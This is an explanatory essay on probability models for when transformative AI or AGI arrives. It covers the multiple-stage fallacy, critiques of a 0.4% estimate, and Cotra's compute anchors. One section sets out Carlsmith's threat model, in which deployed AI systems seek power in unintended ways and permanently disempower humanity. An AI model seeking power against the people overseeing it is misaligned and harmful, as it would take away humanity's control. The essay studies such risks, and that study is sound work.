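# Structured probability models for when transformative AI arrives, and how authorship affects the credibility of forecasts

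## What is being forecast, and how a probability is built from parts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters disagree about when or whether anyone will build it, and they have no past cases on which to base an estimate. Some therefore split the question into parts that are easier to judge, estimate a probability for each, and combine these by the rules of probability. Estimates published in 2023 of the chance of AGI by the start of 2043 ranged from 0.4% to about 45%.

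Such estimates raise two questions. The first is what a structured model can establish when its author chose both the parts and the numbers. The second is how much weight to give forecasters who work or have worked for companies that build AI, as many of the people who know most about AI progress do. Their forecasts might deserve more weight than other people's, less, or the same.

### A definition and a deadline

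A forecaster can assign a probability only to a claim that will turn out true or false, so forecasting when AGI will arrive requires a date and a definition of AGI exact enough for two people to agree on whether it has arrived. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, supplied both for its AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition that followed a larger prize competition from the now-defunct Future Fund. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays on either the probability that someone develops AGI by January 1, 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control over an AGI system, given that AGI arrives by 2070.

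Open Philanthropy defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less. An anonymous panel of its employees judged the entries. The panelists' own probability estimates for AGI arriving by the deadline ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 across six prizes. Two thirds of the judging criteria concerned how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the other third concerned how well it clarified the concepts. This gave entrants some reason to argue for a number outside the panel's range.

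The contest entry *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies ten conditional probabilities to get an unusually low estimate of 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI products at the drug company GSK, wrote it with Ted Sanders, who was a research engineer at OpenAI. They read the contest's definition literally and called what it describes "transformative AGI". For their first five steps to succeed, researchers must develop the algorithms, AI must learn new tasks quickly, running costs must fall far enough, engineers must build suitable robots, and chip and power production must expand. The other five steps are that regulation, war, pandemics, depressions and other disruptions do not delay transformative AGI past the deadline.

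Read literally, the definition is demanding. It does not limit the tasks to desk work, so the pair included cheap, capable robots among their requirements. After they posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested that an AGI could simply hire people for physical jobs. The authors' side replied that it would be silly to call all human work automated if the chief executive were an AGI and everyone else still had to go to work. But in a footnote to the contest rules, the foundation wrote that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI, and it welcomed essays about related concepts such as transformative AI or human-level AI. Another commenter argued on that basis that a superhuman AGI should count even if it is expensive to run. Two entrants could therefore have answered the same contest question in good faith while forecasting different events.

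### Three bars, and one person's odds for each

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. This definition leaves open which abilities produce that effect. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation behind the contest, used a version based on systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which he called PASTA. Another kind of definition requires only that AI match people across intellectual work, at any price. The definition of transformative AGI adds requirements for price, physical tasks and deployment at scale.

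One person's odds can differ widely between these thresholds. Sanders, for example, agreed that AGI is "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI by 2043. In the forum discussion, the authors' side also said that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have given higher probabilities if the contest had asked about AI as smart as humans, or about AI that raises world GDP by more than 100%.

| Bar | What has to be true | Sanders's odds by 2043 |
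|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Above 0.4% if the test is a doubling of world GDP; no figure |
| AGI at high cost | AI matches people across intellectual work, at any price | Far above 0.4%; no figure |
| Transformative AGI | AI does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, at scale | 0.4% |

This is consistent, because every world with transformative AGI also contains AGI. The probability of AGI therefore can't be lower than that of transformative AGI, but it may be a hundred times higher. Either transformative AI or costly AGI could be the more probable, since neither requires the other. Cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities might transform the economy without matching people at everything, and an AGI that costs more per hour than the staff it could replace might exist for years without much effect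 on output. Sanders expects AI and AGI to provide "immense economic value" before the threshold of transformative AGI.

Two forecasters may therefore agree about AI even if one gives a low probability and the other a high one, because they are using different definitions of "transformative". The critic who went into the most detail in the forum thread wrote that he rarely thinks about timelines for such an extreme definition, and prefers to ask when AI will have the economic impact of a simulated human at a given price.

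### Cumulative probability and the median

A forecast for one deadline is one point on a cumulative probability curve. The curve shows the chance that the event will have happened by each year, so it never falls. Karnofsky put the probability of something close enough to PASTA to count as transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 (then fifteen years away), about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Subtracting an earlier point from a later one gives the chance of arrival between the two dates, which is a little under 40% for 2036 to 2060.

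The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%, with the other 50% covering both later arrival and no arrival at all. Karnofsky's median is around 2060. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put transformative AGI at 41% by 2100, so their median is in the 22nd century at the earliest.

A median leaves out the shape of the probability curve, which can matter more than the median to someone planning for the next ten years. When asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%, "without much thought", and described an S-shaped curve that stays near zero at first, rises steeply, then flattens because a long wait would suggest that some ingredient is still missing. A straight line from zero in 2023 to 41% in 2100 would pass through nearly 11% in 2043, more than twenty-five times the figure he and his co-author gave. Scaling a forecast for one year in proportion to time can therefore give a very inaccurate forecast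 for another.

### Multiplying steps and adding paths

A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened, P(B|A) in symbols. The contest's question about catastrophe had this form. Panelists' answers ran from about 5% to about 50%, and a panelist could hold the higher figure while thinking AGI by 2070 unlikely. To find the chance that several things all happen, a forecaster uses the chain rule:

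P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose a traveler has to reach an office before it closes. Her train runs on time with probability 0.8. If it does, she catches the connecting bus with probability 0.9, and if she catches the bus, she arrives before closing with probability 0.95. The probability that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68.

The steps do not have to be independent for a forecaster to multiply their probabilities, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. A commenter on the Allyn-Feuer and Sanders paper objected that multiplication requires independence, but that is true only of unconditional probabilities. Suppose the traveler's train has a 0.8 chance of being on time, and her chance of catching the bus is 0.9 if the train is on time and 0.2 if it is late. The chance that the train is on time and she catches the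 bus is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Her overall chance of catching the bus is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and multiplying 0.8 by 0.76 gives only 0.61. Using unconditional probabilities makes the product too low whenever success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The chain rule avoids this mistake if the forecaster actually imagines the world in which the earlier steps have succeeded, which is hard to do for a world with advanced AI.

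A chain also describes a single route. If the train or the bus fails her, the traveler might take a taxi, and the rule for an alternative path is:

P(success) = P(route 1 works) + P(route 1 fails) × P(route 2 works | route 1 fails)

If a taxi arrives in time in half of those cases, her chance rises from 0.68 to 0.84. The longer the list, the more it matters whether its items are steps or paths. Ten steps that are each 90% likely, given that the earlier ones succeeded, have a 35% chance of all succeeding, while ten independent paths that each have a 10% chance give a 65% chance that at least one works.

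Karnofsky argues for the importance of the present century with a chain of three probabilities. He gives a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If that happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon afterward no longer be the main force in events. If both happen, he gives at least a 50% chance that the new main force will be able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilization that lasts billions of years. The product is at least one in six. His own estimate of the probability that this century is the most important, allowing for more than one sense of "most important", is between 15% and 30%.

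### Three structures for an estimate

Structured forecasts of AGI mostly take one of three forms. One is a chain of steps, in which the forecaster lists events that must all happen by the deadline and multiplies their conditional probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. Readers who disagree with a probability can easily substitute their own, as the pair invited them to do, but the list of events deserves at least as much suspicion. Each event must be necessary, and the calculation must account for any way around it.

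A threshold model focuses on one quantity that AGI presumably requires, usually computing power. The forecaster spreads probability over the amount required, projects how much will be available each year, and compares the two. If R is the unknown requirement and C(t) is the supply in year t, the chance of AGI by year t is P(R ≤ C(t)). As an invented example, suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere within ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the supply starts at the bottom of that range and grows tenfold every four years. The chance of AGI then rises by ten percentage points every four years. If the range covered only five orders of magnitude, the chance would rise twice as fast. A threshold model can also form part of a larger model. For example, in judging whether AGI will be cheap enough to run, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered that early systems might need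 anywhere from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second).

A simulation over time starts from the present state of AI and computes each later period from the one before. This lets it represent feedback. If AI systems speed up AI research, progress this year changes the pace of progress next year, an effect that a fixed list of steps can include only through a few conditional probabilities. In the forum thread, the authors' side and their most detailed critic agreed that the rate of AI self-improvement was probably the biggest difference between them. Forecasters usually run such a model many times with random draws for the uncertain inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. They take the share of runs in which AGI has arrived by a given year as the probability that it arrives by then.

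### Sensitivity and calibration

Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when one input changes. In a chain of multiplied probabilities, the output is most sensitive to the lowest ones. Raising a step from 16% to certainty multiplies the result by more than six, whereas raising a step from 95% to certainty increases it by about a twentieth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities range from 16% to 95%, so a critic can change their result most by disputing the low ones. In the invented threshold model, a tenfold error in the requirement moves every date by four years.

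Some readers also wanted error bars on the 0.4%. One proposed, half joking, a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 50%. Sanders replied that confidence intervals over probabilities make little sense to him, because a probability already expresses the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. The authors' side did allow that one can describe how sensitive a probability is to new information. Another commenter thought uncertainty about the probability was worth tracking because it helps show how valuable further research would be. On either view, the practical question for readers is much the same, namely how far the 0.4% would move if one of the inputs turned out to be wrong.

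A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen, and likewise at every other level. Only a long record can show this. The absence of transformative AGI at the start of 2043 is 1.8 times as likely under a forecast of 0.4% as under one of 45%, but only 1.1 times as likely as under one of 10%. It would therefore barely help distinguish the pair's forecast from that of the panel's most doubtful member. Arrival by then would be much stronger evidence, because it is 25 times as likely under a forecast of 10% as under one of 0.4%. Very low probabilities are hard to check even with a record, because well-calibrated forecasts of 1% and 3% differ by only two events in a hundred.

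Sanders has placed highly in several forecasting competitions. The authors offered this record as a sign that he can distinguish 3% likelihoods from 30% likelihoods reasonably well, but advised against giving it too much weight. In the competition closest to this subject, most of the technology questions had horizons of months to years, so it is a weak test of skill at twenty-year forecasts.

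## Whether multiplying many steps makes the answer too low

Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum dismissed the 0.4% estimate as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined this name for a way of making almost any event look improbable. The forecaster lists many stages leading to the event, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them. Yudkowsky accepts the chain rule but claims that people who use it tend to make three mistakes, all of which lower the product.

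One mistake is conditioning too weakly on the earlier stages. The probability for the fifth stage should be what the forecaster would believe after seeing the first four succeed, but people imagine that world as too similar to the present. If four things they doubted had already happened, they should revise the theory behind their doubts before judging the fifth.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. A forecaster who never gives any stage more than 95% can't give a ten-stage event more than a 60% chance, even if it is certain to happen. With a limit of 80%, the most they can give is 11%. If a ten-stage event really has a 90% chance and its stages are equally likely, each stage must be about 99% likely.

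Finally, forecasters leave out alternative paths, so they count the event as impossible in worlds where it happens without one of the listed stages.

### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast that Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, published in August 2015. Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, from the crowded field of that summer to a last effort by the party to stop him. The New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) explained in a critique that Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

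A forecast can be worded as a conditional and still take too little account of the condition. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduced Silver's passage on the last stage, which begins "If Trump made it this far" and predicts that the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating him. Silver was relying on the political science theory known as "The Party Decides", which holds that party leaders settle the nomination by backing reliable, electable candidates. But to reach the last stage, Trump would already have won a long series of contests against those leaders' wishes. Anyone who had watched this happen would have had good reason to doubt the theory, and so to put his chance at the last stage well above 50%. Raising the probability of all six stages to 70% would have given him a 12% chance of the nomination.

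NECSI objected that Silver had assumed the hurdles were independent and that every candidate faces difficulties, not only Trump. If a similar list of hurdles had given each of the seventeen main candidates a 1.6% chance, their chances would have added up to only 27%, even though one of them was almost certain to win. A forecast of AGI can't be checked this way because AGI has no rival candidates.

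Silver had raised his own estimate before the voting began. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that it stood at 12 or 13% in early January. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes Silver's later view that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". By his own account, multiplying the stages gave an answer six to nine times too low, though the nomination was still unlikely in the summer of 2015. One outcome can't confirm that account. Wang (2016) gave a different explanation in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. He agreed with Silver that the forecast had no real statistical model behind it, and he thought the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. If Wang is right, Silver would have made a better forecast by looking at the polls, regardless of how many stages he listed.

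### A hidden common cause

Weak conditioning causes the largest errors when the stages share a cause that the forecaster can't observe. Suppose AGI requires five advances, and AI research is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly. Each advance has a 90% chance of arriving by the deadline in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow world. The advances are independent within each world.

Taken alone, each advance has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. Multiplying five of these gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The true chance that all five arrive is an average over the two worlds:

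0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 29.6%

The first answer is too low by a factor of nearly four, even though 60% is correct for each advance by itself. The chain rule gives the right answer if the forecaster updates the later probabilities after each success. The first advance is three times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, so its arrival raises the probability of the fast world from 50% to 75%. The chance of the second advance is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is 75% rather than 60%.

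| Advance | Chance that the world is fast, given the earlier advances | Chance of this advance | Chance of all so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 29.6% |

A forecaster who understands this but moves each probability only half as far as she should gets 16%. Almost all of the 29.6% comes from the fast world, so she might do better to study whether the world is fast than to study the five advances.

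A shared deadline can also lower the probability of later steps. In the forum thread, the authors' side pointed out that if someone develops AGI in 2038, only a few years remain before 2043 to train it for nearly every human task. In many of the worlds where one step succeeds by 2043, it succeeds late and leaves little time for the next. A forecaster has to account for this too when conditioning on earlier steps, so the conditional probability of a later step need not be higher than the unconditional one.

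### Whether the ten-step estimate conditions enough

Sanders told a commenter that merely extrapolating base rates would have been "a big blunder". He said he and Allyn-Feuer had assumed that AGI, or something close to it, would rapidly speed up progress and investment. They gave chip manufacturing as an example. They put a 46% probability on chip and power production expanding enough, and said their estimate would have been much, much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

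In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also discuss Silver's six stages and ask whether their own framework is a trick. As a check, they offer their 41% estimate for 2100. Ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 91% to give 41%, compared with about 58% to give their 0.4% for 2043. They are therefore willing to assign high probabilities when they think there is enough time, which fairly answers the suspicion that their method can only produce tiny numbers. It doesn't show whether they chose the right probabilities for 2043.

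Sanders's side also made a less convincing argument, that the product is so small because the component forecasts are quite uncertain. But a forecaster who is unsure about ten steps can't express that uncertainty by giving each step a middling probability, because multiplying those probabilities implies near certainty that the event won't happen. In the example of the fast and slow worlds, not knowing which world is real makes the joint probability higher than the naive product.

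Some critics replied that an estimate can be labelled conditional without having been made that way. One asked why the chance of running AGI cheaply should be only 16% if researchers already had the algorithms, since they would use even expensive AGI to improve software and chips. Another forum user objected to the accusation of a fallacy, because the pair had stated that each estimate was conditional on the earlier ones, and an outsider can't tell whether they had unconditional probabilities in mind or just had different beliefs about AI. This objection seems right. Knowing about the fallacy is a reason to look for a mistake, but a critic still has to pick a step and argue for a different number.

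When commenters did so, they and the authors mostly disagreed about how much AI speeds up its own development before it becomes cheap and general. The authors thought that training an early AGI might take between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations. They could not assume that this AGI would help build the factories and power stations needed to train it, so they could count only the help of its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or expensive AGI. A commenter answered that a world on course for AGI by 2043 would already have very useful AI in 2030 and 2035. The authors agreed, but expected that AI to speed up development about as much as better software tools already have.

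Sanders gave a reason for expecting this. If AI research depends equally on labor and capital, and both have diminishing returns, even a fourfold rise in labor productivity may not change the path very much. In the standard economic formula with equal shares, quadrupling labor only doubles output, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Someone who expects AI to make much better use of each experiment will reject that formula and also want higher probabilities at several of the later steps.

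### Requirements that trade off

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research nonprofit, objected to the structure of the estimate as well as to its numbers. He compared it to asking whether the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its mean, and answering 1/2⁵, or 1/32, because each quantity has to be above its own mean. The correct answer is 1/2, since a high value of one quantity can make up for a low value of another. Conditioning each quantity on the earlier ones more carefully does not fix this error. If the five quantities are independent, each still has a 50% chance of being above its mean after the others have come out high, so 1/32 is the correct probability that all five are above their means, but not that their sum is above its mean.

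Christiano argued that computing power and algorithms can mostly substitute for each other in AI, since better algorithms can get the same result from fewer chips. Similarly, powerful AI might manage with existing robot bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than a human's. He thought war, slow training and a shortage of chips were "factors you should be adding up", because each makes AGI harder to build rather than impossible.

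An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose cheap AGI requires a combined improvement of nine orders of magnitude from algorithms, chip design and spending. Each is expected to contribute 2.5 orders of magnitude by the deadline, with a standard deviation of one, independently of the others. If each has to contribute at least three orders of magnitude, the probability of success is about 0.31³, or 3%. If only the total matters, the probability is about 19%.

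The authors denied making the mistake in Christiano's comparison and repeated that they were multiplying conditional probabilities. Christiano pointed out that this did not answer his objection. They had a better answer about computing power. Their estimate of running costs averages over a wide range of possible requirements, so that step already includes some of the trade-off between algorithms and chips. Christiano had noticed this after his first reading and called part of his own criticism unfair. But at an earlier step, the pair had given a 60% chance that researchers would develop the algorithms for AGI in time. He still could not tell what this 60% was supposed to measure if the possibility of very efficient algorithms came in only at the later step. He thought that success at the step on running costs, taken literally, already implied the conclusion.

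His objection is strongest for the steps on algorithms, speed of learning, running costs and chip supply, which all affect how much useful AI work people can afford. It is weaker for robots, because AI needs some kind of body to do physical work such as cleaning a hospital ward, however cheap it is to run. Even so, AI that is good at research might shorten the time it takes to design and produce robots.

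Christiano also doubted whether the steps on war and other disasters were events at all. The pair had given the step on war a probability of 70%. The authors' side explained that this was the chance that war would not delay transformative AGI past 2043, rather than the chance of avoiding war. They thought that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not cause such a delay. Christiano concluded that the 70% was a discount, meaning the pair's estimate after considering war divided by their estimate before. There is nothing wrong with multiplying by such a discount, but he asked why the list contained only considerations that lengthen the wait, when others would shorten it.

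### Events that could speed up progress

Another commenter, probably the AI researcher Richard Ngo, put numbers on this asymmetry. He first questioned how the pair had conditioned the probabilities of derailments, the events that could delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Much of their worry about war concerned Taiwan, where companies make most of the advanced chips. He argued that Taiwan should matter much less if the world has massively expanded chip production, as an earlier step requires. The authors' side called this a great criticism and conceded that the pair might have relied too much on where chips are made now.

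The critic then proposed a more symmetric model. Besides events that push the world off track for transformative AGI by 2043, it includes events that push the world onto it. His examples were an international race like the space race, scientific breakthroughs from an AGI that is superhuman but expensive, and rapid economic growth that increases investment. He gave each a 5% chance of making the difference in a world that would otherwise miss the deadline. The probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The pair's first five steps give a 1% chance that the world is on track if nothing extreme happens, and their other five give a 38% chance that nothing then derails it. The total is:

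0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

This is about 35 times the pair's estimate. With a 1% chance for each event instead of 5%, the result is still about 3%. The authors' side replied that they had not explicitly assigned probability to such scenarios, and that doing so was "very reasonable" and leads to much higher numbers.

The critic's 14% is somewhat too high by his own logic. He defined the accelerating events as ones that put the world on track, but his formula assumes that transformative AI arrives in every world they put on track. If the usual derailments can also happen in those worlds, 14% becomes about 6%, and 3% becomes about 1.5%. He also anticipated the objection that, on the pair's view, most worlds miss the deadline by decades, so only an enormous accelerating event could make up the difference, while a small delay can make a world that is barely on track miss the deadline. He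 accepted this, given the pair's numbers for the first five steps.

Nobody has studied how likely the accelerating events are, and the critic's 5% was only an illustration. But his calculation shows that the estimate can stay near 0.4% only if the omitted routes have a combined probability well under 1%.

Forecasters can also overlook obstacles, and accounting for these would lower the estimate. An overlooked obstacle that blocks success half the time would cut the 0.4% estimate to 0.2%, whereas an overlooked route with a 5% chance would raise it to more than 5%. If the estimate starts at 50%, the same obstacle cuts it to 25%, but the same route adds only 2.5 percentage points. Forecasters should therefore worry more about missing routes when their estimate is very low and more about missing obstacles when it is high.

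### Experiments on splitting a question

Forecasters might make these mistakes when they multiply steps, but people are also bad at judging conjunctions as a whole. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet was only 48% (0.9⁷). People seem to judge a long conjunction by its individual steps and forget how quickly the risk of failure accumulates. Someone who imagines a smooth path to AGI may make the same mistake, and multiplying the steps would correct it.

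How a forecaster splits the question can introduce a different error. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. When they asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about the causes of deaths in the United States, they found that splitting an event into its parts made it seem more probable. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but when other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% and 53%.

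Allyn-Feuer and Sanders separately estimated the chances that regulation, war, pandemics, depressions and other disruptions would derail progress toward AGI. Together these estimates imply a 62% chance of derailment. Support theory predicts that people would give a lower figure if asked a single question about whether any disruption would cause a fatal delay. The same bias can make a forecast of AGI too high, rather than too low, when a forecaster lists many separate routes to AGI and combines their chances. If she gives each of ten independent routes a 10% chance when the true chance is 3%, she gets a 65% chance that at least one succeeds instead of 26%.

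Possibilities that a forecaster leaves off the list get too little weight. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. People who saw the full list assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group, whose list left out several major categories, assigned 14%, but would have assigned 46.8% if they had noticed what was missing. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's point about alternative paths, and equally for the worry about obstacles nobody has thought of.

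In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon ran an experiment to test whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate. They randomly assigned 151 people either to estimate unfamiliar quantities directly or to estimate components from which the researchers calculated the answer. Decomposition gave more accurate answers, especially on problems the participants knew little about.

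In *Judgmental Decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found limits to this advantage. They reanalyzed fifteen problems from earlier studies. Decomposition improved accuracy on the nine whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on the other six. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems and found similar results. On problems whose answers were not extreme and uncertain, decomposition often made the estimates worse.

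These experiments were mostly about quantities, such as how much of some product Americans used in a year. Their finding that decomposition helps when a problem is very uncertain may not extend to the arrival of AGI. When a person guesses one component of a quantity too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel in the multiplication. They don't cancel if a forecaster underestimates every step for the same reason. If ten probabilities are each a tenth too low, their product is 65% too low.

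Businesses offer a more favorable precedent. Marketers often estimate what share of website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get past each step, and this generally works better than guessing the final share. But they can measure the steps on thousands of earlier visitors. A forum user who looked for other cases in which such a chain had succeeded or failed found too few to tell whether the method usually makes forecasts worse.

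### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind in AI safety is about catastrophe rather than arrival dates. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises, to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

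| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI with advanced abilities that makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
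| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith described the numbers as subjective and unstable, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all the premises, which would raise the estimate by a fifth to two fifths. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made no comparable allowance. In a reply to a critic, Carlsmith accepted that multiple-stage fallacies were a concern, but thought that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold.

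*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes through an argument closely related to Carlsmith's but with different claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. A forecaster who adds this claim to Carlsmith's list as a separate step should find that some of her other probabilities rise to compensate, because dividing an event more finely does not make it less likely. She can test her forecast without waiting until 2070 by lengthening the list in this way. If her answer falls every time, she is probably not conditioning properly.

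Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad's numbers implied 0.00002%, or two chances in ten million, and the numbers from Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, implied more than 77%. Multiplying the steps turns moderate disagreements about each one into large disagreements about the result. For example, someone who gives all six premises 90% gets 53%, and someone who gives them all 50% gets 1.6%.

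An analyst who compared the reviewers' answers found that those who gave high odds to one premise also tended to give high odds to others, but put almost no weight on this because there were so few reviewers. Such a pattern would be a reason to combine forecasts carefully. Suppose one person gives each of five steps 90% and another gives each 30%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 59% and 0.2%, which average to 29.6%. Averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gives 7.8%, which is the same error as in the example of the fast and slow worlds.

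Multiplying many steps can also make safety look improbable. Some pessimists argue that the first AI more capable than humans will differ from its predecessors in many ways, and that its developers must handle every difference correctly on the first attempt. If there are two dozen such problems and each has a 95% chance of being solved, multiplying gives only a 29% chance of solving them all. But if developers have already solved twenty, then probably either they are competent or the problems are easier than they looked, and either would raise the odds of solving the rest.

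About a year after finishing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the premises' probabilities are enough to produce this change. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and leaving the last alone, doubles the product, though none rises by more than twelve percentage points.

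## Estimates from computing power and from base rates

A threshold model can account for Christiano's point that better algorithms make up for a shortage of chips, because it measures both in the same unit. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind after discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei, both advisers to the foundation at the time. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model and when someone could afford it.

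Cotra applied the usual definition of transformative AI (TAI) to many copies of a single model. She pictured economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. AI might cause this by taking over a wide range of jobs, or by speeding up research so much that other transformative technologies soon followed.

### From the brain to a training run

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it works through examples. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough for general intelligence. She estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 designs would need about ten times as much. She inferred from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than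 the brain has synapses.

Her formula for the total, with the central values of its constants, is:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. The last part, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of examples the model needs, which Cotra estimated from how existing models' need for data grows with their size. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. H may be about one word for a model learning to write grammatical English, and could be years for a model learning to pick up new professions.

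With Cotra's central values, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, training takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Her full calculation, which uses a range for every input, has a lower median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. The language model GPT-3 had processed roughly 3,000 years' worth of human reading but was still far less useful than a person in almost any job. Animals probably acquired their ability to learn through natural selection over generations lasting months or years, so training might need equally long trials. But she also saw several ways to avoid such long trials. People can reward behavior they expect to help later, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones.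 OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, for instance, learned to win twenty-minute games with a horizon of about two minutes.

### The anchors and their weights

The brain can serve as a guide in several ways, so Cotra made six estimates, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability of being about right.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 10²⁸ | 5% |
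| Short horizon | A network that performs about ten times as much computation per second as the brain, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The same computation per second, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and H of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
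| Long horizon | The same network, with H around a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s, like a tiny worm, and that this lasted about 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, and she doubted that AI would need so much. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP in training, which is less than one second of evolution's computation. If AI research were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

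At the low end, the lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a child's brain performs by adulthood. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because AI models need far more data than people do, and because human inventions usually take much more energy to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She still found the anchor hard to believe, because companies could already afford training runs of nearly that size and had strong reasons to try them. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of this anchor's distribution.

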